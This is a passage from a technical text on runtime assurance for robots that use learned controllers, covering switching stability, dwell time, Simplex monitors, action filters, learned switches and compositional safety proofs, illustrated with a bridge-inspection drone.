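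Between steps, the arm returned to a fixed pose in the middle of the workspace, which made the next skill's starting states more alike. The bridge drone can do something similar by slowing almost to a hover before the gust module starts, so the table includes a speed limit for that handover. The handover from the gust module to the retreat module can't be controlled this way, because the wind, confidence and fault triggers can stop the network anywhere along the pier, at whatever speed and tilt the drone has reached. The retreat module has to work from all of those starting states, which is a good reason to write it as conventional code, since an engineer can then calculate which states it can handle.

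### Stable controllers that become unstable together

Switching between modules can make the robot unstable even if every module can handle the state it receives. *Stability of hybrid systems* shows this with a standard pair of linear systems. Each describes how a point (x, y) moves over time, and the target is the origin.

- System 1: dx/dt = −x − 100y, dy/dt = 10x − y
- System 2: dx/dt = −x + 10y, dy/dt = −100x − y

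Both systems have eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6i. The negative real part means that each system on its own brings the point to the origin, and the imaginary part means that the point goes around the origin about five times a second as it approaches. The path is about three times as wide as it is high in system 1, and about three times as high as it is wide in system 2.

One trigger switches to system 1 when the point reaches the y axis, and another switches to system 2 when it reaches the x axis. From (0, 1), system 1 carries the point a quarter of the way round its wide path, reaching the x axis at (−3.01, 0) after 0.05 seconds. If system 1 kept running, another 0.05 seconds would bring the point back to within 0.91 of the origin. Instead, system 2 takes over and carries it up its tall path to (0, 9.05), where system 1 starts again. The point's distance from the origin grows about ninefold every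 tenth of a second, and after half a second it is more than 60,000 times its starting value.

Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, explain that in such cases, frequent switching adds energy faster than the systems can absorb it. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, turns this into a test in which each system has an energy function, a quantity that falls while that system is running. The combination is stable if, each time a system starts again, its energy is lower than when it last stopped. A suitable function for system 1 is x² + 10y². It equals about 9 when system 1 first stops and about 820 when it starts again, so the pair fails the test.

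A drone's controllers would rarely be as badly matched as these two, but checking each controller separately can't rule out instability. A smooth handover doesn't rule it out either. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* concerns pairs of stable systems that produce the same motion at the moment of the switch and can still be unstable together. Simulation has limits too, since *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) shows that a system can be stable under every repeating pattern of switches but unstable under an irregular one. Branicky's test is also hard to apply to a neural network, which has no ready-made energy function.

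### Dwell time and hysteresis

The usual remedy is to switch less often. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues (2007) explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that a family of individually stable systems remains stable if the switching between them is slow enough, and that the problem is to find out how slow. The minimum time between two switches is called the dwell time. In the example, after t seconds in either system, the point is at most √10 · e⁻ᵗ times as far from the origin as when that system started. This factor drops below 1 after about 1.15 seconds. If each system runs for at least that long, the point is closer to the origin at each switch than at the previous one, and the pair is stable.

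A strict dwell time is awkward near a bridge. It keeps a module running after a trigger has called for a stop, and at half a metre per second the drone covers almost 0.6 metres in 1.15 seconds. Lin and Antsaklis describe a looser version, the average dwell time τₐ, which limits the number of switches N in the first t seconds:

N ≤ N₀ + t/τₐ

N₀ is an allowance for quick switches. With N₀ = 2 and τₐ = 15 seconds, the drone may switch at most six times in the first minute, and two of them may come almost together. Lin and Antsaklis show that switching between stable linear systems keeps the whole system stable if the average time between switches is long enough. A designer can therefore let the gust module stop at any moment and apply the delay only to restarting it.

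The guarantee requires every system to be stable on its own. If one is unstable, perhaps because a sensor has failed, staying in it too long can cause instability. Fault triggers should therefore override any dwell time.

Hysteresis reduces switching by using different limits for starting and stopping. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might turn the heating on at 19 and off at 21, so that small changes around 20 have no effect. In the drone's table, the gust module starts only when the wind is below 6 metres per second but keeps running until the wind exceeds 8.

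Suppose the wind is steady at 7.9 metres per second, and the drone estimates it every 10 milliseconds with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a single limit of 8, about 42 per cent of the readings exceed it, and if the errors are independent, the drone changes module about 49 times a second. With a restart limit of 6, a reading falls low enough to restart the network only about once every two minutes. Under the table's rule, the wind must also stay below 6 for five seconds, which in practice rules out a restart at this wind speed.

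Hysteresis can also create a dwell time. Lin and Antsaklis point out that when two switching boundaries lie apart, the system needs time to travel between them. The retreat ends 6 metres from the pier and the gust module starts within 3 metres, so a drone that approaches at half a metre per second needs at least six seconds to get back within 3 metres. The wind can drop from 9 to 5 in a moment, so the five-second condition has to provide the delay for the wind thresholds.

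Sutton and colleagues assumed that an option can continue only where it could also have started. Separate start and stop limits break this assumption, so the network's training has to cover winds up to 8 metres per second, even though the network never starts in winds above 6. The behaviour tree also has to store whether the network is already running, because in winds between 6 and 8 the right choice depends on that as well as on the current wind.

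### Modules that undo each other's work

Switching loops can occur even without noise or unstable controllers. In *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees*, Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to steer a simulated point to a goal on the far side of a forbidden area. One network learned to reach the goal and the other to leave the forbidden area. The first drove the point straight toward the goal and into the area, where the behavior tree switched control to the second, which drove the point back out the way it had come. Then the first drove it in again. Each network did what it was trained to do, and each trigger worked correctly. A longer dwell time would have slowed this loop without ending it.

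The team found the same problem with a simulated warehouse robot that fetched items while a forklift moved around it. The movement network sometimes dropped the item, so the behaviour tree switched back to the grasping network. The robot lost an item in 55 per cent of 1,000 test episodes and completed the job in 78 per cent. Rietz and colleagues then trained the networks with a filter that blocks actions likely to undo a finished step, based on a theorem about when behaviour trees reach their goal. The robot no longer dropped items, and it completed 93 per cent of the jobs.

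Adding the filter after training made performance worse, with only 44 per cent of jobs completed, because the networks had learned to rely on actions that the filter blocked. For example, a network that had learned to place an item by dropping it from too high could no longer finish, so the robot ran out of time.

A much simpler safeguard is to limit the number of retreats in a flight. Without a limit, the bridge drone could get stuck repeatedly starting a pass, meeting a gust at the same corner of the pier and retreating. One more line in the trigger table would prevent this by making the drone return and land after its third retreat. The inspection would be incomplete, but the drone would land with some battery left.

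### Triggers depend on estimates

Every trigger acts on a measurement or an estimate, so an error in that number changes where the trigger fires. If the drone estimates distance with a camera and a trained network, and the network overestimates by 0.4 metres on wet concrete, the 0.7-metre limit takes effect when the drone is 0.3 metres from the pier. The designer can add the largest expected error to the limit, but for a learned estimator that error may be unknown on surfaces that were absent from its training.

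The problem is worse if the gust module uses the same distance estimate, because a single error can then make the network fly too close and keep the trigger from stopping it. A trigger is an independent check only if its information comes from a separate source. A laser rangefinder would be better for the distance trigger, even if the network still uses the camera. When the rangefinder and camera distances differ by more than 0.3 metres, the fault trigger in the table starts a retreat. The drone can fly away from the pier without identifying which sensor is wrong.

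Wind is harder to measure independently. Small drones often carry no wind sensor and estimate the wind from how far they have to tilt to stay in place. While the gust module is in control, that tilt depends partly on the network's own commands, so a network that flies badly can also distort the wind estimate that is meant to trigger its stop.

A good sensor is useless if its readings don't reach the component that needs them. In a separate test by Qin and colleagues, a wiring error made an action filter check a fixed point that the robot arm never occupied.

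Simulated experiments mostly avoid these problems. For example, the simulator gave Rietz and colleagues' warehouse robot the forklift's exact position and speed, but the best version of the robot still came too close to the forklift in 19 per cent of episodes. The robot's networks had to learn from experience how the forklift moved, and its exact position wasn't enough to predict where it would go next.

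## Guarding a learned module with a monitor and a fallback controller

A trigger that shuts off the network 0.7 metres from the pier protects the drone only if the retreat module can stop the drone within that distance. The stopping distance depends on the drone's speed, how hard it can brake and how quickly the software reacts. Engineers can calculate such limits using runtime assurance, which protects a robot in operation with either a monitor and a fallback controller or an action filter.

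### Simplex switching

In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted fallback controller can take over from a newer one. The design depends on the safe set, the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the robot out of harm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines this set by two conditions. No state in the set is harmful, and the fallback controller, started from any state in the set, keeps the robot in the set. One of the paper's examples is a wheeled rover whose fallback controller brakes. At speed v, with a braking rate b, the rover needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its safe set contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is farther away than that.

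At each time step, the monitor and the two controllers do the following:

1. The network computes a command u₁ from the current state x.
2. The monitor uses a model of the robot, f, to predict the next state, f(x, u₁).
3. If that state is in the safe set S, the network's command goes to the motors.
4. If it is not, the monitor discards the command and sends the fallback controller's command u₂ instead.

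As a formula, the motors receive

u = u₁ if f(x, u₁) ∈ S, and u = u₂ otherwise.

A robot that starts in S stays in S, because each step uses either a command that the monitor has found will keep it there or a fallback command, which always does. This is true whatever the network commands, so the engineer doesn't have to analyse the network, but does have to know S, the model and the robot's current state accurately. If the model is uncertain, the monitor can compute every state the robot might reach in one step and switch to the fallback if any of them is outside S.

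The monitor has to predict whether the drone will leave the safe set, which happens well before a collision. A simpler, popular method is to look a short way ahead and switch only if the monitor predicts a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is unsafe. Suppose a drone is 6 metres from a wall, flying towards it at 8 metres per second. A monitor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead predicts no collision, but a drone that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 8 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whichever controller flies it.

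### How early the monitor must act

SOTER, the framework that Desai and colleagues built for their surveillance drone, applies a stricter version of this rule. Its monitor doesn't examine the network's proposed command. It assumes that the network might give any command the motors can carry out, and it switches if any of them could take the drone out of the safe set within two checking periods:

switch to the fallback controller if Reach(x, any command, 2Δ) ⊄ S

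Here Δ is the time between checks, and Reach is the set of all states the drone could get to in the given time. The rule covers the next two periods because the next check comes one period later, and the fallback controller may then take up to another period to issue its first command.

For the drone flying at the wall, the worst command is full acceleration. Over a time T = 2Δ, a drone with speed v and acceleration a travels vT + ½aT² and reaches a speed of v + aT. If it can brake as hard as it accelerates, it then needs (v + aT)²/(2a) to stop. The monitor has to switch when the distance to the wall is no more than the sum of the two distances. With v = 8 metres per second and a = 4 metres per second squared, the results are:

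| Time between checks | Distance covered in two periods | Speed reached | Braking distance | Distance at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 s | 2.6 m | 9.2 m/s | 10.6 m | about 13 m |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 12 m/s | 18 m | 28 m |

The drone and its brakes are the same in both rows, but the slower monitor has to take control 15 metres earlier because the network could do more harm before being overridden.

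Wind lengthens these distances. If a gust can push the drone towards the wall at 1 metre per second squared, then in the worst case the drone accelerates at 5 metres per second squared and brakes at only 3, and the first distance grows from 13 metres to about 18. For the bridge drone, which flies at half a metre per second, the same calculation with checks every 0.15 seconds gives 0.69 metres in still air and 1.04 metres in that gust. The 0.7-metre trigger would therefore leave just enough room to stop in still air, but not in the gust.

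### Three guards on one drone

Desai and colleagues gave their drone three separate guards, each with its own monitor and fallback controller.

The first guard protects the planner, which chooses waypoints. The team deliberately added bugs to an off-the-shelf search algorithm, so some of its routes ran through obstacles. The guard is meant to keep those routes from reaching the rest of the system.

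The second protects the motion module, which steers from one waypoint to the next. In the team's code example, the fallback controller runs every 60 milliseconds and the monitor every 150. The team generated the fallback controller with FaSTrack, a tool that produces controllers with a guarantee about how closely they follow a path.

The third protects the battery. Its safe set contains every state with some charge left, and its fallback controller lands the drone. If B is the current charge, C the most that any command could use in two checking periods and L the charge needed to land from the drone's greatest height, the monitor switches when

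B − C < L

Charge changes slowly, so this monitor can run much less often than the one for motion. A drone over a river would need a larger L, enough to fly back to the bank.

This design suggests why splitting a system makes guards easier to build. The battery monitor needs only the charge level as input, and the planner's guard needs only the route and the map. But the team divided the system by function and hazard rather than into stages such as take-off and inspection, and all three guards operate throughout the flight.

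On average, the drone flew a short test course in 10 seconds with only the untrusted controller, which could hit obstacles. It took 14 seconds with the guard and 24 with only the fallback controller. Desai and colleagues also flew the guarded drone between random points in simulation for 104 hours, covering about 1,500 kilometres. The untrusted controllers were in control more than 96 per cent of the time. The fallback controllers took over and prevented a likely failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times, about once every three hours.

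In every crash, the monitor had correctly switched to the fallback controller, but the computer had not run it in time. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 successful interventions, as the paper's wording implies, the guards failed in almost a quarter of the emergencies. The safety proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, which an ordinary operating system doesn't ensure. The team expected a real-time operating system to prevent these crashes but left that for later work. The team also gave no crash count for unguarded flights of the same length.

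The 2018 study also assumes that the drone's position estimate is accurate within known bounds, that every obstacle is fixed and on the map, and that there is no wind. A bridge inspection would break these assumptions. The gust module exists because of the wind, so its guard would need a limit on how hard a gust can push, and the guarantee would not apply to stronger gusts.

### Handing control back

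In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller kept control until a person re-enabled the other controller. Under that rule, one bad gust in the first minute would end the bridge inspection. Desai and colleagues added a rule that automatically returns control to the network when the drone enters S′, a smaller set from which no command can take the drone out of S within two checking periods.

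This guarantees that the network keeps control for at least one period, which may be too short to be useful. Suppose the fallback controller has stopped the drone 0.4 metres from the wall, with checks every 0.15 seconds. A stationary drone needs only 0.36 metres to pass the test, so the network regains control. If the network accelerates the drone towards the wall again, the monitor takes over at the next check, so the drone stays safe but makes no progress.

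Phan and colleagues add hysteresis to the switching between controllers. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, their simulated rover switches to the fallback controller if the next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The learned controller regains control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which rules out another switch for the next four steps.

Under another proposed rule, the monitor simulates the robot for T steps with the network in charge, and it returns control to the network only if it would not have to intervene during that time. This rule is based on what the network would actually do, so it can return control sooner than a rule that allows for every possible command. A poor simulation may cause more switching, but it doesn't make the robot less safe, because the monitor keeps checking every command after the handover.

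Their design, the Neural Simplex Architecture, also retrains the network while the fallback controller has control. The network keeps outputting commands, but they don't reach the motors. A simulation predicts what each command would have done, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the safe set. The rover's monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs through a field of obstacles. The team then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it reached its target in 865 runs and gave a command that would have triggered the monitor in 100. After retraining, it reached its target in 970 and gave such a command in 8. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network may have improved partly by learning that particular field. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on the network, so retraining doesn't affect it.

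A fallback controller can sometimes do little. In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas that delivers insulin to a patient with diabetes, it can only turn the pump off. It cannot remove insulin already delivered, so the monitor has to act before the overdose, when blood sugar may still look normal. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and, after retraining, in none of the remaining 9,600.

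### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex switching is abrupt, since the network has full control until the monitor takes all of it away. An action filter leaves the network in charge and alters its command only as far as safety requires. The usual version relies on a barrier function h(x), a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter finds the command u that

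minimises ‖u − u₁‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

The first part keeps u as close as possible to the network's command u₁. The second limits how fast the safety margin h may shrink. With γ = 1 per second, a margin of 8 metres may shrink by at most 8 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1 metre per second. At the edge of the safe set, the margin must not shrink.

For the drone flying at the wall, a suitable margin is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/8. Its rate of change is −v(1 + u/4), where u is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, so the condition becomes

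u ≤ 4(γh/v − 1)

At 8 metres per second with γ = 1, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 24 m | 16 m | 4 m/s², the drone's maximum |
| 16 m | 8 m | 0 |
| 12 m | 4 m | −2 m/s², moderate braking |
| 8 m | 0 | −4 m/s², full braking |

When the drone is 12 metres away, the filter raises a braking command of 1 metre per second squared from the network to 2, but passes a command of 3 unchanged. Each correction is as small as the condition permits, but corrections can begin as far out as 24 metres, whereas the switching monitor did not intervene until 13. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. With γ = 2, it has no effect beyond 16 metres.

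The formula assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. A filter that runs at intervals needs an extra margin, for the same reason that SOTER's monitor looks two periods ahead. There may be no command that satisfies every condition, such as when the drone is between a pier and a cable, so a designer may still need a fallback controller. Miller and colleagues add that barrier functions are hard to construct when nobody knows in advance where the dangerous regions are.

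If a robot has a limited number of states and actions, the filter can be a table of the actions permitted in each state, which researchers usually call a shield. Building the table requires a model of the robot and can take a lot of computing time.

### Limits that need no model

Plain limits on a network's output are much easier to build, because they don't require a safe set or a model of the robot's motion. UniLabSim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide for developers who move trained networks onto robots with joints, places these checks between the network and the motors:

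- A format check rejects a command that has the wrong shape or contains a value that is not a finite number.
- A range clamp replaces a joint target beyond the permitted range with the nearest permitted one.
- A step clamp rejects or reduces a command that differs too much from the previous one.
- A rate limit, applied after the clamps, restricts how fast the target may change.
- A watchdog acts when no new command arrives in time, either by holding the last safe target or by putting the robot into a safe state.
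- A tilt monitor reports a fault when the robot leans too far.
- A stop button cuts power to the joints at once.

Some of these responses suit an arm or a walking robot better than a drone. An arm that holds its last joint target stays still. But if a drone's network commands motor forces, holding an uneven last command rolls the drone over, and cutting the power makes it fall. So for the gust module, the watchdog should start the retreat.

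Simple limits on commands also make monitoring easier. Desai and colleagues' method requires knowing only which commands can reach the motors, and a clamp makes that set smaller. When the bridge drone was flying at half a metre per second, its monitor had to switch to the fallback controller 0.69 metres from the pier because the network might accelerate. If conventional code caps the speed at that value, the drone covers at most 0.15 metres in two checking periods and needs another 0.03 metres to stop, so the monitor can wait until the drone is 0.18 metres away in still air, plus whatever margin the designer adds for gusts and measurement error.

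Developers often leave even these limits out. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, reports that the script supplied for running OpenVLA, a large model that controls robots from images and written instructions, sends the model's output to the motors without any bounds check. Gupta also found that one common choice of speed limit cut off many of the movements in expert demonstrations, so it is better to derive the limits from the demonstrations. In simulated tests of three learned controllers, limits derived this way lowered task success from 58 to 57 per cent, from 56.5 to 54.5 per cent and from 62 to 56 per cent. None of these drops is statistically significant, but the last comparison had only 50 episodes on each side, too few to rule out a real loss.

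### A filter that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues showed in 2026 that a guard can prevent nearly all safety violations yet leave a robot unable to complete its tasks. They put an action filter on simulated robot arms and injected bursts of unsafe commands. They ran each of six tasks for 50 episodes with the filter and 50 without. The filter removed 98 to 100 per cent of the safety violations on the five single-arm tasks and added less than 0.03 milliseconds per command. With the filter on, however, the robot completed none of the six tasks.

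The cause was a keep-out zone in the middle of the workspace. The zone was 10 centimetres wide, and the filter added an 8-centimetre margin on each side, which made a 26-centimetre block in a space the arm had to cross. When the arm's hand was inside the block, the filter replaced the entire command with zeros, including the part that controlled the gripper. It did this even to commands that would have moved the hand out. On the five single-arm tasks, it discarded about 98 to 100 per cent of all commands, and the violations disappeared because the arm barely moved.

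The share of discarded commands is much better evidence that the filter had paralysed the robot than the success rates are. Four of the single-arm tasks used untrained networks that could not have completed them anyway, and the trained network on the fifth never succeeded even without the filter. Only the two-armed task had any successes without the filter, and its rate fell from 2 per cent to zero, a difference of one episode in 50.

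In the two-armed task, the filter checked the position of only the first arm, so it missed unsafe movements by the second. It removed just 34.9 per cent of the violations, even though it discarded three-quarters of the commands.

The team had originally recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot finished its task, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored best. Qin and colleagues recommend replaying a movement known to be good before testing the filter against attacks. Here, the filter would have blocked that movement at once. They also recommend checking that the position the filter receives is the one the robot reports. This check would have caught the wiring error mentioned earlier, but correcting that error did not help, because the badly placed zone alone was enough to stop the arm.

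Given these results, a test report should also give the share of commands that the filter changes, since a figure near 100 per cent means that the network is no longer controlling the robot. The trial should start with a network that usually completes the task without the filter, because otherwise it can't show whether the filter reduces performance. UniLabSim recommends testing a safety layer by sending it a command that is not a number, sending it one outside the permitted range, and cutting off the commands altogether. These tests are worth doing, but they check only how the layer handles bad input, not whether it lets good commands through.

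Desai and colleagues measured both performance and safety. Their flight times and the 96 per cent of time spent under the untrusted controllers show that the guarded drone could still do its job. However, the protection failed in 34 cases, and the drone crashed.

### When nobody can calculate the safe set

A drone in turbulent air may have too many interacting variables for anyone to compute its safe set exactly. One alternative is to learn from simulated flights when to switch to the fallback controller. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) did this for a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace. The fallback controller turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the flight. The simulator had more than 250 variables, and the team set its random winds so that the unguarded drone left the box in about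 a quarter of flights.

The switch calculates two weighted sums, one for continuing and one for opening the parachute, and takes the action with the higher sum. The researchers ruled out a neural network for this job because it would be as hard to verify as the controller it guarded. The inputs are the drone's distance from the edge of the box, its velocity, the horizontal wind and whether the parachute is already open. The switch learned its weights through training that penalised it for letting the drone leave the box and, less severely, for opening the parachute.

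At the same rate of parachute openings, the learned switch kept the drone inside the box more often than a rule that opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge. This is plausible because a drone flying along the edge is in less danger than one flying straight at the edge from the same distance, and a distance rule treats them alike. But the switch came with no guarantee, and the simulated parachute added drag only to the drone's vertical motion, whereas a real one would also drift with the wind, perhaps out of the box.

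Miller and colleagues trained a neural network as the switch, partly because switching at the edge of the safe set can be too cautious. In some states the fallback controller would crash but the untrusted one would fly on safely, and a Simplex monitor never lets the robot enter them. The team gave the switch a reward of 1 for every step on which it used the untrusted controller, and a penalty for entering a harmful state:

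p = −r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

Here r is the largest reward for one step, n is the number of states the system can be in, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less (it is unrelated to the filter's γ). The penalty is so large that no amount of reward can make up for it. In practice, Miller and colleagues set n to the maximum number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,500 times the largest reward for one step. They prove that any switching rule that achieves the best possible total never enters a harmful state, provided that total is not negative.

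In simulated cruise control, the learned switch used the untrusted controller 54 to 72 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 19 per cent for a switch that computed reachable states. When one aircraft followed another among obstacles, the learned switch used it 86 to 89 per cent of the time and the other switch about 65 per cent. The learned switch did worse in two other scenarios, including one with four aircraft following a leader. It decided in 3 to 6 milliseconds, whereas computing the reachable states for the four aircraft took 876 milliseconds.

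The proof applies to the best possible rule, which a trained network only approximates. The team therefore tested the network after each round of training and chose from the versions that had stayed safe. The chosen versions had no failures in 100 randomised runs of each scenario, though the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. A designer who used such a switch would have to test two networks instead of one.

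### Failure detectors for large robot models

Exact safe sets are even harder to obtain for large models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Such a model may reach for the wrong cup at a safe speed, and no set of positions and velocities describes that mistake. Researchers have therefore built detectors for signs of failure. Gupta mentions three that require training. SAFE learns to recognise failure from the model's internal activity, FIPER trains an additional network, and Sentinel monitors whether the model's behaviour stays consistent over time.

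Gupta's own detector needs no training and uses only the commands. The study compared several warning signs on three controllers in simulation. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned list of movements, Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a smooth movement, and ACT outputs a short sequence of movements at a time. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed a block to a target, and ACT passed a cube from one robot arm to another. The score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode shows more of the warning sign than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

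| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands that reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerky motion | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals were the best sign of failure for all three, probably because a controller that keeps changing direction is making no progress. Speed violations predicted little, which Gupta calls a blind spot in the most common safety check. But a speed limit is meant to prevent violent movements, and it can do that without predicting whether the robot will finish its task, so a designer needs both kinds of check.

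The scores also don't show that a monitor could raise the alarm early enough for the fallback controller to act. Gupta calculated each sign over a whole episode, by which point the robot had already succeeded or failed, and didn't measure how early a monitor could recognise the pattern. The three controllers are also fairly small, with 38 to 262 million parameters, and Gupta didn't test larger models such as OpenVLA.

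Reversals may be a poor warning sign for the gust module. A drone holding its position in turbulent air has to keep correcting in one direction and then the other, so a network that works well could produce as many reversals as a failing one. The designer would have to record successful flights in similar wind and set the alarm threshold above the reversal rate in those flights.

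## Showing that the combined modules stay safe and finish the task

A designer who has chosen the modules, triggers and guards still has to show that the combined system avoids harm and eventually finishes the task. For example, a bridge-inspection drone that retreats from the pier at every gust may never hit it, but won't complete the inspection. Checking each module separately isn't enough, because switching between stable controllers can make the system unstable, and modules that work on their own can undo each other's progress.

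### A safety proof that ignores what the network learned

Sprague and Ögren prove both properties for their behaviour tree, which makes these checks at every tick:

- Sequence
  - Fallback: "safe?", otherwise the emergency controller
  - Fallback: "within the time limit?", otherwise the model-based controller
  - Learned controller

The model-based controller is conventional code that can do the network's job, usually more slowly. Let O be the set of harmful states, such as those in which the drone touches the pier, and let S be the set of states in which the emergency controller stays inactive. The proof of safety has three conditions:

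1. There is a set I of states from which the emergency controller never enters O and always brings the system back to S within a fixed time.
2. I contains every reachable state within a distance d of S.
3. The learned and model-based controllers always move the state by less than d in one time step.

In symbols, the last two conditions are

{x : dist(x, S) ≤ d} ⊂ I and ‖f(x) − x‖ < d

where f(x) is the state one step after x under either of those two controllers.

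Suppose the system is in S and the network gives the worst possible command. One step later, the state is still in S or less than d outside it, so it is in I. If it has left S, the emergency controller takes over at the next tick and returns it to S without passing through O. The same argument applies to every later step. The proof's only assumption about the network is that its commands move the state less than d per step.

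Without that limit, the state could jump from S straight into O, or to a place where the emergency controller can no longer help. If the tree ticks every 10 milliseconds and conventional code caps the bridge drone's speed at half a metre per second, the drone moves at most 5 millimetres between ticks. If the computer stalls for a fifth of a second, the drone moves 10 centimetres and may cross the whole band where the emergency controller was meant to act. A late fallback controller caused every crash in the simulated flights that Desai and colleagues ran with SOTER. The distance d also covers every quantity in the state, so a sudden tilt counts as movement. The paper's equations don't account for wind, so a designer would have to add the effect of the strongest expected gust to d.

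### How the controllers could block each other

The emergency controller and the model-based controller could keep the drone safe but hand control back and forth for ever. Suppose the conventional code has to fly the drone within 0.6 metres of the pier to get round a ledge, but the emergency controller takes over at 0.7 metres and hands back control as soon as the drone is outside that distance. The drone would then approach the ledge and retreat from it until its battery ran low.

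To rule this out, Sprague and Ögren add conditions on the model-based controller. Let G be the goal, and let R be a set of states from which the model-based controller reaches G within a fixed time without leaving R on the way. The learned controller must have the same goal, and once its time limit has passed, it may not run again. The theorem then requires

S = R ∪ G

If S left out part of R, the emergency controller could interrupt a manoeuvre that was about to succeed, as at the ledge. If S contained states outside R and G, the model-based controller might keep the drone moving among those states without reaching the goal. The emergency controller would not intervene, because the drone would be in no danger.

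When all the conditions hold, the system reaches its goal within the sum of the network's time limit, the emergency controller's longest recovery and the model-based controller's longest run. With 90 seconds for the network, 20 for a retreat and 300 for a slow conventional pass, the bridge drone would finish a pass in at most 410 seconds. The battery has to last that long, even if the network usually finishes in a minute.

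An exact match between S and R ∪ G is hard to achieve and to check. Sprague and Ögren's second theorem replaces it with hysteresis, using a small region S′ and a large region S″:

S′ ⊂ R ∪ G ⊂ S″

The emergency controller takes over when the state leaves S″ and keeps control until the state is inside S′. From there, the model-based controller can reach the goal without leaving S″, so the emergency controller doesn't interrupt it. S″ may also contain states from which the model-based controller can't reach the goal, but from any such state the system must leave S″ within a finite time. The emergency controller then moves the system into S′, and the model-based controller reaches the goal on its next attempt.

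The guarantee of finishing therefore comes entirely from the conventional controller, and the network can only make the job quicker or more efficient. This suits a task that conventional code does reliably but slowly. It is less suited to the bridge drone, whose designer added a network because conventional code flies poorly in gusts near the pier. If that code can't complete a pass in such wind, no suitable set R exists, and only the safety half of the theorem applies.

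### Swinging up a pendulum

In Sprague and Ögren's example, a pole hangs from a simulated cart on a straight track. A controller has to swing the pole upright and balance it with the cart at the centre by pushing the cart left and right. Harm is defined as the cart running too far along the track.

The team calculated a large number of optimal swing-ups and trained a network on 354,918 pairs of states and commands from them. The network performed poorly very close to the upright position, so the learned branch of the tree switches to the model-based controller's formula there. The emergency controller pushes the cart back at full force if it passes a distance D from the centre, then brings it almost to rest at the centre before giving up control. The small region S′ is therefore the set of states with the cart near the centre and nearly still, and the large region S″ is the set with the cart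 within D. (The paper's proof for the example swaps these two labels, but its code agrees with the theorem.)

The last column of the table gives the total push, added up over the swing-up without regard to direction.

| Controller | Time to finish | Control effort |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 10.25 s | 3.70 N·s |
| Network alone | 10.25 s | 3.73 N·s |
| Model-based alone | 20.16 s | 8.40 N·s |
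| Behaviour tree with all three | 14.79 s | 4.48 N·s |

The combination used 47 per cent less effort than the model-based controller and finished 27 per cent sooner. Compared with the network alone, it took 44 per cent longer and used 20 per cent more effort. The time limit may explain much of this extra time and effort. In the run that illustrates the limit, the model-based controller takes over at 10 seconds, a quarter of a second before the network would have finished. If the comparison used the same limit, a slightly longer one might have removed most of the delay, but the guaranteed finish would have been later.

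The proof also needs a very long track. It sets D at π²(π + ū), where ū is the strongest push, so D is at least 31 times the length of the pole. The cart then needs a further 2D to stop, so the track must extend more than 90 pole lengths on each side of the centre. In the run that demonstrates an emergency, the emergency controller takes over at 4 pole lengths. At that distance, the published bound no longer guarantees that the model-based controller stays inside the limit, so the proof of finishing doesn't cover that run. To apply to a real track, the proof would need a tighter bound on how far the cart travels under the conventional controller.

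### Multiplying success rates

Without a conventional controller that always succeeds, a designer can still calculate how often a chain of modules will succeed. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use modules of the kind described earlier, with entry states, exit states and a time limit T, and add a minimum success probability p. A module meets its requirement if

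P(reach an exit state within T steps, starting from s) ≥ p for every entry state s

They join the modules in a high-level model, a kind of map that treats states as the same place if the same modules can start from them. Running a module leads to the next place with probability p and to a failure state with probability 1 − p. Their theorem is that if every module meets its requirement, the real system reaches its goal at least as often as the high-level model predicts. For modules that run one after another, this means

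P(whole task succeeds) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This bound is a product of probabilities, but it doesn't require the modules' successes to be independent. After the first module succeeds, the drone may be in an easy or a difficult exit state, depending on how that module flew. Each of these states is an entry state of the second module, which succeeds from any of them with probability at least p₂. The second module's chance of success is therefore at least p₂ whatever happened before, and the same reasoning applies to each later module. The argument works only if the state includes everything that affects the next module's chances.

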